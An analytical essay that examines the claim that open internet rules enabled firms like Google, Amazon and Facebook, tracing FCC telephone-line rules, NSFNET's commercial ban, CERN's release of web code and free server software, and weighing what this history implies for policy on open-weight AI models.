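# Open Internet Rules, the Firms That Grew on Them, and What the History Says About Open-Weight AI Models

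## The argument and the terms it uses

In January 2026 Tom Wheeler spoke in Brussels at the tenth anniversary of the European Union's open internet rules, which bar internet providers from blocking or slowing others' services. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted similar rules in 2015. In the published version of the speech, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he wrote that today's large platforms, which such rules helped, championed openness while they were growing. He said they "used openness as a ladder for themselves, and then pulled it up", and he thought they were now doing the same in artificial intelligence (AI).

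The ladder often turns up in disputes about open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Governments have considered restricting them. In July 2026, for example, The Wall Street Journal reported on a debate in Washington over models from Chinese laboratories. People who oppose restriction often appeal to the history of the internet, and their argument has three steps:

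1. The dependence claim: later technology firms, such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, needed open rules in order to arise.
2. The reversal claim: firms that grew on open rules later lobbied or acted against openness.
3. The transfer claim: the lesson of that history applies to open-weight models, so governments should not let AI incumbents (firms already established in the market) restrict them.

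Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. If the firms needed open rules and have supported them ever since, the case for openness would still hold, because it rests on what open rules did for newcomers. If the firms turned against openness but would have grown just as large without it, their behaviour might still harm competitors, but history would give no reason to think that the next generation of firms needs open rules. The reversal claim mainly adds a reason for suspicion. When an incumbent tells a government that open models are dangerous, officials should ask what it stands to gain, though they cannot judge from the answer whether the danger is real.

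The reversal claim also conflates how the firms ran their businesses with how they lobbied. In *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (speech as delivered), Wheeler (2026) accused the firms of building "closed discriminatory superstructures" on top of the open internet. That charge is about how they controlled data, distribution and markets. A company can shut rivals out of its own system while it petitions the government to keep broadband open, so proving that it excluded rivals does not prove that it lobbied against open internet rules.

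The transfer claim can fail even if the argument gets the history right. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that sorting AI into "open" and "closed" comes from software and fits AI badly. Openness in software mostly meant access to the source code. An AI system has at least eight components by their count, including computing power, training data, weights, records of how the system runs, and the people who build it, and each can be more or less open. A lesson about source code may therefore not hold for someone who downloads the weights and gets little else.

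The strong form of the dependence claim is that no such firms would have existed without open rules. Air Street Press, the publication of an investment firm, illustrates this with an imagined internet of 2024 controlled by AT&T and AOL, where pages load slowly, Yahoo indexes only the pages that the two companies approve, and Amazon is still a bookshop. The weak form is that open rules made such firms more likely or more numerous. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) stay close to the weak form in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, when they say that free code makes it "much easier to form a company or build a new service".

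The two forms need different evidence. The strong form is a counterfactual, and a single giant that grew on a closed network would be a counterexample to a strict version of it. The weak form concerns costs and the number of new firms, which researchers can compare between countries or periods. Air Street Press cites a Harvard Business School analysis which found that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open-source code did not exist. A bill of that size would surely have kept some founders out, but the figure doesn't show whether the founders of Google or Amazon would have been among them. The weak form is enough for most policy purposes, since a government that wants more new firms has a reason to keep a rule that produces them, though it then matters how many more firms the rule produces and at what cost.

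### Networks, layers and models

When somebody opens a web page, their computer sends a request across several networks to another computer, which sends the page back. This works because both computers follow the same protocols, which are agreed rules for the form and order of the messages that machines exchange. Anyone may write software that follows the internet's public protocols, and it will work with other software that follows them.

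An internet provider, such as AT&T or Verizon, sells homes and businesses their internet connection. All of a customer's traffic passes over the provider's lines, so the provider can block a service, slow it down or charge it for passage. Net neutrality rules forbid broadband providers from doing any of these. The rules resemble common carriage, a much older legal duty that requires the owner of a network to carry everyone's traffic on non-discriminatory terms.

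Engineers describe such systems as a stack of layers, with wires at the bottom, then protocols, operating systems, and applications such as search engines. In *The end of Internet history?* (2010), Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", called the internet the first communications system to build in a separation between transport, applications and content. This separation lets a student build a search engine without the telephone company changing anything. It also means that one layer can be open while the next one up is closed, which is the situation Wheeler described. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, also described layers in his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), writing that one company once tried to own the front door to the web and that the same play is now running "one layer up".

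A platform is a system on which other firms build products or reach customers, such as an app store, a social network or Amazon's marketplace. Programs connect to a platform through an application programming interface (API), a channel that the platform's owner can open, price or close. Many of the best-known AI models, including Claude and GPT, are available only through an API. The customer's program sends a request to the developer's computers and receives an answer, but the customer never has a copy of the model and so is exposed to the developer's decisions. According to Brookings, when OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on them faced costly migrations.

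Open-source software comes with a licence that permanently grants anyone the freedom to use, study, change and share its code. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition. Its July 2026 statement, *Openness Made All of This Possible*, applies the same four freedoms to AI systems.

Open-weight models meet that standard only in part. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model, adapt it by further training, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. But the file does not show how to train such a model from scratch. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. He classes Alibaba's Qwen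 and the models of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as open-weight, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as open-source. Some releases fall in between, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, which comes with much but not all of its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

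### Three things called openness

"Open" has meant different things even within the history of one industry. In *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo reviewed Wu's account of the American telephone and found that each of its open periods was open in a different sense. After the first Bell patents expired in 1894, the market was open in the sense that small rivals could enter it cheaply, and by 1907 they had slightly more telephones in service than Bell. But the more commercial of those rivals fought against rules that would have made telephone companies connect to one another's networks.

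In the argument about AI, the word "open" covers at least three things. The most demanding is a duty on a gatekeeper, the owner of a bottleneck, to carry others on equal terms. Wheeler had this kind of openness in mind when he said that open broadband kept dominant networks from "extorting digital platforms". In the podcast conversation *‘The Age of Extraction’* (Turner Lee and Wu, 2025), Wu imagined a power company without such a duty. It keeps raising its prices, and one day it announces that only its own refrigerators may be plugged in. A duty takes something away from the owner, so it needs an enforcer, and a later government can repeal it.

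A legal permission allows an activity, and a legal immunity shields the people who engage in it from lawsuits. Neither compels anyone. The best-known example of either is Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Lawyers call this intermediary immunity. A site with this immunity may still delete posts or turn users away. The burden falls on people harmed by a post, who can no longer sue the site.

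A voluntary gift of code or weights is work that a developer publishes under a licence though nobody could have made it do so. Copies already in circulation remain available after the developer stops releasing new work. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that technology companies signed in July 2026, acknowledges as a risk that developers cannot control weights once they are released. But developers can decide whether to release later work. OpenAI published GPT-1 and GPT-2, kept the leading models that followed closed, and released open weights again in August 2025. Developers also share their work for different reasons. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, Kelkar (2026) describes sharing source code as a means that has served different ends. He writes that the free-software movement set out to give freedom to computer users and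 ended up giving it to developers.

Net neutrality is an awkward precedent for open-weight models because it imposed duties on network owners, whereas advocates of open weights mostly want the government to let developers release their models voluntarily. The transfer claim may still hold, but supporting it requires a reason to expect that voluntary openness will achieve what mandatory openness did.

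### Who makes the argument

Wheeler presents the argument as a case for competition policy. He sees bottlenecks in data, computing power and the models themselves, and he wants access to data to be non-discriminatory, much as access to networks was. Wheeler said that open models are cheaper and often perform comparably, yet closed ones take about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue because developers who have built on a closed model find it costly to leave.

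The Open Source Initiative bases its version of the argument on AI rather than the internet. In July 2026, it argued that every AI system in the headlines exists because researchers shared their work. It said that researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for anyone to build on, and that closed laboratories still train their models with open-source software. In its view, incumbents are welcome to compete on quality and service but should not ask the government to shut open models out of the American market.

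Investors and advocates for start-ups worry most about regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, wrote that dominant companies begin as start-ups and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by securing laws that newcomers cannot cope with. Contrary Research's *From Open Internet to Closed AI* (2023), a short essay by the investor Kyle Harrison, contains all three steps. Harrison saw a "near-perfect parallel" between the internet of the 1990s and AI, and wrote that the larger AI companies were the most eager to lobby for rules on AI.

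Wu's version is the broadest. It holds that new media begin open and end up controlled by one company or a cartel, and it covers the telephone, radio and film as well as the internet. In 2010 Wu was still unsure whether the internet would go the same way. Fifteen years later, in his conversation with Turner Lee, he said that enthusiasts of the early internet had wrongly assumed that platforms would stay open for ever, and that his main worry about AI was that the big platforms would buy up the firms that might have challenged them.

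## Rules that made telephone companies carry other firms' data

From the 1960s until broadband spread around 2000, people mostly reached distant computers over telephone lines. Until 1984 those lines usually belonged to AT&T, whose Bell System ran local service in most of the country and nearly all long-distance service. As a common carrier under the Communications Act of 1934, AT&T had to file a tariff, a public list of services, prices and conditions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could reject conditions that were unreasonable or discriminatory.

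Common carriage alone gave data firms limited help, because AT&T offered its tariffs to all customers alike but attached conditions that kept newcomers out. Customers could not plug their own equipment into the public network, and they could not freely share a leased line with another company or resell capacity on it. *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”* (Blevins, 2016) uses the agency's archives to trace how the FCC removed these conditions in the 1960s and 1970s. Removing each condition made independent data services cheaper or better.

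### Attaching outside equipment

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing the caller. AT&T's tariff barred attachments the company had not supplied, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them privately without harming the public. But the cup had no electrical connection to the network, and AT&T continued to refuse devices that did.

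One of these was the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter, a Texan, developed in the late 1950s. It linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so that someone on a ranch or an oil field could talk to a caller on the telephone network. AT&T forbade its customers to use it, and some said the company had taken their telephones away. Carter sued under antitrust law, the court referred the matter to the FCC, and in June 1968 the FCC ruled unanimously that AT&T's restrictions were illegal.

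For data services, the important outside device was the modem, which converts a computer's data into tones that a telephone line can carry and converts them back at the other end. Customers on the public network had been leasing modems from AT&T. These cost more than independent ones and, according to Blevins, worked less well because AT&T built one general-purpose type for everybody. AT&T said that outside equipment could harm the network, but it weakened this argument by generally letting businesses attach their own equipment to private lines.

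The 1968 ruling took about ten years to become a right that customers could rely on. AT&T first responded by requiring anyone with outside equipment to lease a protective device from AT&T. Some state regulators kept their own bans. The FCC held further proceedings and wrote technical standards, known as Part 68, under which carriers must accept any harmless device that meets them. It also had to defeat the states in court in 1976 and 1977. By 1979, according to a trade association, hundreds of companies were making modems, terminals and storage devices.

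### Leasing and sharing lines

Early data services ran mostly on private lines, dedicated connections between two points that stayed open all day. A stockbroker who needed prices only while the market was open still paid for all 24 hours. Two banks that used the same distant computer could have halved the cost by sharing a line, but AT&T's tariff prevented this. The next speed up from 2,000 bits a second was 50,000, so a firm that needed 5,000 had to buy ten times that capacity.

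The FCC addressed this in two ways. One was to let other companies build lines, starting in 1969 with MCI. MCI had applied in 1963 to offer private lines by microwave radio between Chicago and St Louis, and it promised to let customers share them. Dozens of firms then applied to build nearly 2,000 more microwave stations, and in 1971 the FCC adopted general rules that allowed such specialised carriers into the market. These carriers still needed Bell's local lines to reach their customers, and Bell refused to connect them until the FCC ordered it to.

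The FCC's Resale Order of 1976 also made carriers drop their remaining limits on sharing and reselling leased lines. A company with little capital could now lease a large line from AT&T, divide it, add some data processing and sell the result to many customers. Internet providers later built their businesses on leased lines in much the same way.

### The Computer Inquiries

The FCC also had to decide whether a firm that sold data services over telephone lines was legally a telephone company. The question was awkward, according to Robert Cannon's *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (2003), because two people with access to the same mainframe computer could leave each other messages, a cheap substitute for the telegrams that the FCC regulated. The telephone companies also had large computers that stood partly idle outside peak hours, and they wanted to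 sell the spare capacity. They would then be competing with data firms that depended on them for lines.

In the first proceeding, Computer I (1966 to 1971), the FCC decided to keep regulating communications, leave data processing unregulated, and judge services that mixed the two case by case. It let carriers sell data processing, but required the larger ones to do so through a subsidiary with its own equipment, accounts and directors. Data firms had feared that a carrier would sell data services below cost and recover the loss from telephone customers who had no other provider. The rule did not affect AT&T, because a 1956 antitrust settlement already confined the company to communications.

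Within a few years cheap microprocessors had put computing power into the terminals at the ends of the line, and the old categories no longer fitted. In Computer II, which it decided in 1980, the FCC drew a new line between two kinds of service:

- A basic service is pure transmission. It carries the customer's information from one place to another without changing it, as a telephone call or a leased line does.
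- An enhanced service is anything more than that, such as an online database that answers a customer's queries. Internet access later fell into this category.

Basic services remained under common carriage rules, but enhanced services were exempt. Carriers could sell both, though AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate company. Any carrier that owned its lines and sold enhanced services also had to offer the transmission alone to competitors on the same terms it gave itself, a requirement lawyers call unbundling.

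In 1986, Computer III offered the Bell companies a way to avoid the separate-subsidiary requirement. According to Cannon's guide to the rules, *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* (2001), a Bell company had to publish a plan showing that rivals would get connections as good as its own, including installation and repair, and had to divide its network into elements that rivals could buy separately. A federal appeals court threw out part of the scheme, but the FCC kept the plans in force with an interim order.

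The FCC left data services unregulated but regulated the telephone lines that carried them. Some writers overlook the lines and present this history as one of government keeping out of the way. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, a staff paper for the FCC, credited the agency with a thirty-year tradition of "unregulating" data services, which is accurate about the services but misleading about the lines. The FCC left data processing alone partly because it saw no economic barrier to entering the market. But a new firm could enter only if it could get a line, and the FCC's control of the carriers ensured that it could. Blevins reviewed the comments on Computer I, including the carriers' own, and found no one who proposed deregulating transmission itself.

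Kevin Werbach, who worked on internet policy at the FCC, later changed his emphasis. In *Digital Tornado* (1997), he called limited government intervention a major reason for the internet's rapid growth in the United States. In a later article, *The Federal Computer Commission*, he wrote that the conventional wisdom about a computer industry thriving without regulation "is wrong".

### The exemption from per-minute charges

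Other firms had a right to use the line, but its price was still unsettled. In 1983, as the break-up of AT&T approached, the FCC set up access charges, under which long-distance companies paid local telephone companies, mostly by the minute, to use the local lines at each end of a call. Data services used those lines in a similar way. A subscriber dialled a local number, and the data then travelled to a computer in another state.

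The FCC nevertheless exempted data services and some other firms from access charges. These firms had been paying ordinary local business rates, and the agency feared that a sudden jump in their costs, which it called "rate shock", would disrupt them. Legally, only carriers owed access charges, and the FCC classified enhanced service providers as end users of the telephone network, like shops or dentists' offices.

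An internet provider therefore rented business lines for a flat monthly fee and paid nothing for the calls that came in on them. Its subscribers usually paid a flat fee for local calls too, so the typical user saw "a usage charge of zero", as Werbach put it in 1997.

At an access charge of 3 cents a minute, a figure chosen for illustration, the local telephone company would have billed an internet provider $54 a month for a subscriber who was online for 30 hours (1,800 minutes). Unlimited internet access cost about $20 a month in the late 1990s, after AT&T began selling it for $19.95 in early 1996. A provider that passed on the whole charge would have had to raise its price to $74. Even a charge of 1.1 cents a minute would have doubled the price. In practice, people would have spent less time online, and providers would probably have billed them by the hour.

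The $20 subscription depended on the exemption, but also on flat-rate local calling and on upstream network operators, who tended not to charge internet providers by the minute either. In 1987, four years after the exemption began, consumer online services still cost $4 to $12 an hour, so 30 hours would have cost at least $120. A charge of 3 cents a minute, or $1.80 an hour, would have raised those prices by 15 to 45 percent. Flat prices came later, and a provider selling unlimited time for $20 could not have survived a per-minute charge.

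### The proposal of 1987

The FCC had meant the exemption to be temporary. It ended the exemption for resellers of long-distance service in 1986, and in June 1987 it proposed ending the one for data services too. That November, in *Amendment of Part 69 of the Commission's Rules Relating to Private Networks*, it restated its reasoning that data services did not cover the cost of their use of the local network, so other users paid too large a share.

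The proposal drew formal comments from 129 parties. Most of the Bell companies supported it, as did several state regulators and the National Consumers League. The League and the New York Attorney General argued that people who only made telephone calls might be subsidising people who used data services. Online services such as CompuServe, computer makers including Apple and IBM, and many of their customers opposed the proposal. Quantum Computer Services, which later renamed itself America Online, was among the firms that commissioned an economic study for the opponents. The study estimated that the cheaper online services had at most one million subscribers, about 1 percent of American households.

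Telenet, a data network, estimated that the charges would lower long-distance rates by at most half of one percent. Telenet had an interest in a low figure, but if its estimate was roughly right, the exemption cost each telephone customer very little and was worth a great deal to a small industry.

The FCC dropped the proposal in 1988, explaining in its order, *Amendments of Part 69*, that the timing was bad. The Bell companies had just filed their plans for opening their networks under Computer III, and data firms might have to rebuild their systems to use the opened networks. In March a court had also allowed the Bell companies into some online services for the first time since the break-up. The agency thought access charges on top of these changes could disrupt the industry. It conceded that the exemption might discriminate against other users of the network, but held that any such discrimination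 was reasonable for the time being. Werbach writes more bluntly that the FCC withdrew the proposal after "intense opposition".

The FCC let data services pay less than long-distance companies as a temporary measure, and kept the lower rates because withdrawing them was risky and unpopular, rather than because it had decided on principle that data services should pay less. In December 1996, with the web growing fast, it tentatively decided to keep them again. The lower rates went further than common carriage requires, since they gave data services better terms than long-distance companies for much the same use of the line. Other telephone customers made up the difference.

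### How much the Inquiries mattered

Cannon, who was a lawyer at the FCC, wrote that the Computer Inquiries "were a necessary precondition for the success of the Internet". In his view, the agency restrained the carriers for the direct benefit of computer networks and, by treating each layer separately, helped create separate markets for telephone service, internet access, applications and content. He concluded more mildly that the FCC's actions may not have invented the internet but "certainly contributed to its success".

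Blevins thinks that Cannon and most other scholars have cause and effect backwards. Data services had been growing quickly for a decade when the FCC issued its Computer II decision in 1980. The agency had at first wanted to keep regulating some enhanced services, but it gave up largely because there were by then thousands of vendors and it could not find a workable line between them. Blevins says Computer I mattered even less, because the FCC applied its rules in only two cases, both about services that carriers were selling. He also argues that Computer II was meant to help AT&T enter the data business, and points out that AT&T defended the decision in court.

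Computer I may have done some damage by leaving the status of electronic messaging unclear. History of Computer Communications, an online history, quotes a remark from the period about the ARPANET, the government research network that preceded the internet. According to the remark, anyone who offered such a network commercially to the public would have had to operate as a common carrier under the FCC's rules at the time.

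Blevins credits the decisions on equipment, new carriers and resale, and above all the threat of competition. His best evidence is how quickly AT&T moved when competition threatened it. It cut its private-line prices after the FCC allowed large companies to build their own microwave networks in 1959. It offered line sharing while MCI's application was pending, though it had earlier said the public didn't need it. When more carriers applied, it announced a digital network for 1975. Blevins also credits the Inquiries with one important role, as a public record of complaints. Businesses had sent in thousands of pages about AT&T's prices and restrictions. MCI cited them to support its application, and the FCC relied on them when it opened the market in 1971.

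His argument from timing is convincing for the business data services of the 1970s but weaker for the home internet of the 1990s, when the 1980 rules had been in force for years. AT&T's price cuts after 1959 went to customers large enough to build their own networks, and smaller customers kept paying the old rates. A household with a modem was in the position of those smaller customers, since it usually had only one telephone company to choose from. The local company's duty to sell transmission on equal terms protected the household's internet provider when the Bell companies were entering the same business. By 2001 there were about 7,100 internet providers in North America, according to Cannon's guide, and most Americans could choose among at least seven. Computer II also defined the category of "enhanced" services, which the FCC used in 1983 to decide who was exempt from access charges.

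Blevins objects that unbundling would have helped little if carriers could still have restricted resale and equipment. He is surely right, but this implies that internet providers needed both sets of rules, including Computer II. It is harder to say whether any of the rules was strictly necessary. Neither author compares the United States with a country that lacked them, so their work supports the weak form of the dependence claim better than the strong one.

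The disagreement also gives little support to the view that the internet grew because government stood back. Blevins attributes the open internet to "aggressive regulatory enforcement over many years" rather than to the Inquiries. AT&T was a common carrier throughout the period and still discriminated against competitors for years, until the FCC decided to use powers it had held since 1934.

### Broadband without the duties

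All these duties applied to telephone companies. When cable companies began selling internet access in the late 1990s, independent providers asked for the right to use cable lines as they used telephone lines. The cable companies argued that Computer II had freed services combining transmission with processing from regulation, while the independents argued that it had required line owners to sell transmission separately. The independents' reading fit the history better, since in 1980 the FCC had freed only services that ran on top of regulated lines.

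In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable internet access was a "single, integrated information service". The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had replaced the term "enhanced service" with "information service". Under the ruling, there was no separate transmission service to which common carriage rules could apply. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, challenged the ruling and won in a federal appeals court in 2003. In June 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three. The majority found the law ambiguous and deferred to the FCC's reading without saying it was the best one.

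Telephone companies then questioned why they had to follow rules that their cable rivals did not. In August 2005 the FCC put DSL (broadband over telephone lines) in the same regulatory category as cable broadband. After a one-year transition, telephone companies no longer had to sell DSL transmission to competing internet providers.

The main argument for these decisions was that the monopoly had ended. In a reply to Cannon, the Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank, argued that broadband providers no longer had the market power that had worried the FCC at the time of the Inquiries. Blevins replied in 2016 that most customers could buy from only one cable company and that faster connections had in effect become a cable monopoly. Both sides accept the FCC's old test, which is to regulate a layer that lacks competition, but they disagree about whether one cable company and one telephone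 company give a household enough competition.

Amazon, Google and Facebook all started while telephone companies had to carry other firms' data, though Facebook started in 2004, near the end of that period. Most of their early American users could switch internet providers without changing the line into the house. After 2005, broadband customers generally bought internet access from the company that owned the line, and the debate in Washington moved to net neutrality.

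## Public protocols and free software as cheap inputs for new firms

The carriers had to carry a household's data as far as its internet provider. A founder in the late 1990s also needed a way for customers on thousands of other networks to reach the new service, a page format their computers could display, and software to run the servers. From about 1995 anyone could use all three without paying a licence fee or asking for approval, though founders still had to pay for computers, a connection and staff.

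### The end-to-end design

Data crosses the internet under two protocols, IP and TCP. The sending computer splits the data into packets and labels each one with its destination, as IP requires. Routers, the machines that join networks, read the label and pass the packet on, but they may lose some packets. TCP runs on the computers at the two ends, which put the packets back in order and resend any that went missing. Because a router needs only the address, it can carry traffic for applications invented after it was built.

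*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a general reason for leaving so much to the computers at the ends of the network. Some functions can work completely and correctly only with the application's help, so the application must still do the work even if the network also performs them. The paper's main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network may drop part of the file, a disk may misread it, or either computer may crash, and a perfectly reliable network would remove only the first of these threats. A careful program therefore has the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to the sending computer, which compares it with the original file's checksum. If the two differ, the program tries again. Extra reliability inside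 the network reduces the number of retries, but the program still has to make this check.

Programmers at MIT trusted a network that checked every packet on each hop between gateways. The check did not cover data being copied inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes during that copying about once in every million bytes. These errors corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them with old printouts by hand.

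The paper, which the Defense Department's research agency helped to fund, is about engineering trade-offs. It accepts some error correction inside the network for the sake of speed, and it does not discuss start-ups or permission. But it observes that many applications share the lower layers of a system, so a function built into those layers adds overhead even for applications that don't need it. Providers were not obliged to follow the design. They could install equipment to inspect packets and slow some of them down, which is why the later dispute over net neutrality was about rules.

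### The ban on commercial traffic

The main American network ran on open protocols, but that did not give businesses the right to use it. From 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds scientific research, paid for NSFNET, a national backbone. It connected regional networks, which connected universities. Merit's *NSFNET*, the final report of the Michigan university consortium that ran the upgraded backbone, puts NSF's spending at $57.9 million over seven and a half years. The state of Michigan added $5 million, and IBM and MCI gave more equipment, staff time and money than they had agreed to. The number of connected networks rose from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995.

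Until June 1990, NSF's acceptable use policy required all traffic on the backbone to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities", though according to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), the NSF official Steve Wolff read this liberally. A revision then loosened the wording. John Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalled that he and his colleagues could then sell connections without asking customers what research purpose they had. But the version that NSF (1992) issued in June 1992 still ruled out most for-profit activity. It allowed announcements of new products for use in research, "but not advertising of any kind". An online bookshop or a search engine funded by advertisements would have broken this policy.

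The regional networks wanted business customers to help cover their costs. A Merit manager asked whether Michigan would have to build a second network if Ford Motor wanted to join the one that served the state's universities.

Some companies had meanwhile built their own backbones. Mitchell Kapor (1992), in *Kapor's Full Testimony (long)*, told a House subcommittee that more than 3,000 firms could already reach one another through the Commercial Internet Exchange, whose members swapped traffic of any kind. Nearly 60 percent of the computing sites registered on the internet belonged to commercial organisations. Businesses were therefore on the internet despite the ban, but it restricted commercial traffic with the universities and regional networks behind the backbone, and Kapor said that uncertainty about the policy deterred many firms from joining. He also objected that NSF had let only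 one company sell commercial connections across the backbone, a subsidiary of Advanced Network & Services, which IBM, MCI and Merit had set up in 1990. As chairman of the exchange, Kapor was speaking for that subsidiary's competitors.

In October 1992 the U.S. Congress passed the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992*, which authorised NSF to support networks that carried substantial traffic beyond research and education, as long as the additional uses tended to make the networks better for those purposes. NSF decided to stop running a backbone. In 1993 it invited bids to run access points where private providers would exchange traffic. It kept funding the regional networks for four more years, in decreasing amounts, so that they could buy service from commercial providers, and it required those providers to connect to the access points. NSF shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995,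 and Amazon opened its online shop that July.

The commercial internet therefore needed the government to lift a restriction, but NSF had placed that restriction on a network it was paying for. Kapor, who wanted the agency out of the market, told Congress that federal support had played "a critical role" when nobody yet knew how to build large public data networks. NSF also made interconnection a condition of its funding, rather than leaving private networks to decide whether to connect to one another.

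### The release of the web's code

Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. On 30 April 1993, CERN put his basic browser, server program and library of shared code into the public domain. CERN's *Licensing the Web* quotes the statement, in which the laboratory "relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code". Anyone could now write and sell a browser or a server, and a shop could put up a website without paying the web's inventor.

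European governments fund CERN, and its founding convention of 1953 requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (CERN Courier, 2019) traces the release to that clause. In November 1994 CERN changed the terms for the next version of its server program. It kept the copyright so that no company could claim the code as its own, and gave everyone a permanent right to use and modify the code free of charge.

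The history of Gopher, a rival system, suggests what a fee might have done to the web. Programmers at the University of Minnesota released Gopher in 1991. It used text menus to help people find information on the internet, and for a time it had far more users than the web. In early 1993 the university announced that for-profit users would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on their size and business. Many users had contributed code and felt betrayed. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) reports that Gopher traffic still grew by 997 percent that year, while web traffic grew by 341,634 percent from a tiny base. Berners-Lee later blamed the fee for Gopher's decline in his memoir (passage reproduced in VDict, 2001), and one of Gopher's own programmers told MinnPost that the fee "socially killed Gopher".

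But the web was also becoming a better product. Christopher Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, counts the 1993 release of Mosaic, a graphical browser from the University of Illinois, as a major milestone in the web's rise. Modem speeds doubled in 1994, which made the wait for pictures tolerable, and Gopher had only text. The fee and the better browser arrived within months of each other, so we cannot tell from this episode how much each contributed to Gopher's decline. It does suggest that even a fee charged only to businesses could drive away volunteers who were improving a system.

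### Free server software

A website of any size needs several kinds of software, and by the late 1990s there was a free program for each. Developers called the usual combination LAMP, after its parts:

- Linux is an operating system, the software that controls the computer itself. Thousands of independent developers wrote it, according to Fortune (2013), and from the late 1990s companies including Oracle, IBM, Dell and HP supported it.
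- Apache is a web server, which receives a browser's request and returns a page. Volunteers began it in 1995 by improving a server program that the University of Illinois had given away.
- MySQL is a database, which stores things like customer accounts and orders. A Swedish company developed it, offered it free under an open-source licence, and sold other licences to firms that wanted different terms.
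- PHP is a language for programs that assemble a page afresh for each visitor. Rasmus Lerdorf wrote the first version to maintain his own home page.

Volunteers mattered most to free software at the start. By the time large companies relied on it, some of the biggest computer makers were also backing it because they sold machines and services to go with it.

Netscape and Microsoft both offered web servers that competed with Apache, which was free. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, a long-standing advocate of open source, argues that Apache beat them because the two companies put every feature they could into their products, while Apache stayed small and let outsiders add extensions without waiting for the next release. He credits this kind of software with letting Google and Amazon grow outside Microsoft's control. But he points out that Unix developed as a collaborative project under AT&T's proprietary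 licence, and that OpenOffice, whose code was open, never attracted much of a community. If he is right, a free licence was only part of what made programs like Apache useful to new firms.

### What Google, Amazon and Facebook built

Google started as a research project at Stanford. Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* describes a prototype that held at least 24 million pages. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, collected them. The web's open protocols let Google reach its users and collect pages without negotiating with millions of publishers. The prototype ran on Linux and on Solaris, a proprietary version of Unix, according to *Google SearchEngine*, a set of University of Ottawa lecture slides on the paper.

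In 1999 Larry Page ordered racks of servers built mostly from desktop computer parts. AIwire (2014) gives the price as $109,200 a rack and just under $2.3 million in all, a little less than a tenth of the venture capital Google had raised. The company kept to this approach as it grew. Barroso, Dean and Hölzle (2003), in *Web Search for a Planet*, reported that Google was running more than 15,000 ordinary PCs, and compared two ways of buying computing power at the prices of the time:

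| | Rack of 88 PC-type servers | One high-end server |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $278,000 | $758,000 |
| Processors | 176 | 8 |
| Memory | 176 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Disk space | 7 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Price per processor | about $1,600 | about $95,000 |

The cheap machines failed more often, so Google wrote software that kept several copies of everything and worked around the failures. The saving in the table comes from hardware prices, not free software. Free software provided a separate saving, because a company that buys thousands of small machines would otherwise pay for thousands of operating system licences. At $500 a machine, a figure assumed here for illustration, licences would have added about 16 percent to the price of the rack and $7.5 million across 15,000 computers. That would have been a serious cost, but much smaller than the price difference between ordinary PCs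 and high-end servers.

Amazon ran on proprietary Unix systems for its first years and switched to Linux around 2001. Smith, summarising a news report on Linux.com, cites Amazon's regulatory filing, which shows that quarterly technology expenses fell by about a quarter, from $71 million to $54 million. Linux advocates widely quoted the saving, but in the filing Amazon also credited falling prices for data and telecommunications, which were unrelated to Linux. Red Hat's *Amazon.com*, a software vendor's summary of the project, shows that Amazon moved to cheaper machines with Intel processors at the same time. By then Amazon was a large public company under pressure to cut costs. It had needed the web and the freedom to sell over it from the start, while free server software helped reduce its running costs later.

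Facebook best fits the usual picture of a company started by a student. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the first version in PHP with a MySQL database and put it online from Harvard in February 2004. David Kirkpatrick's *The Facebook Effect* (2010) puts the first hosting bill at $85 a month. A student could pay that without an investor and test the idea on real users before looking for one.

### The $8.8 trillion estimate

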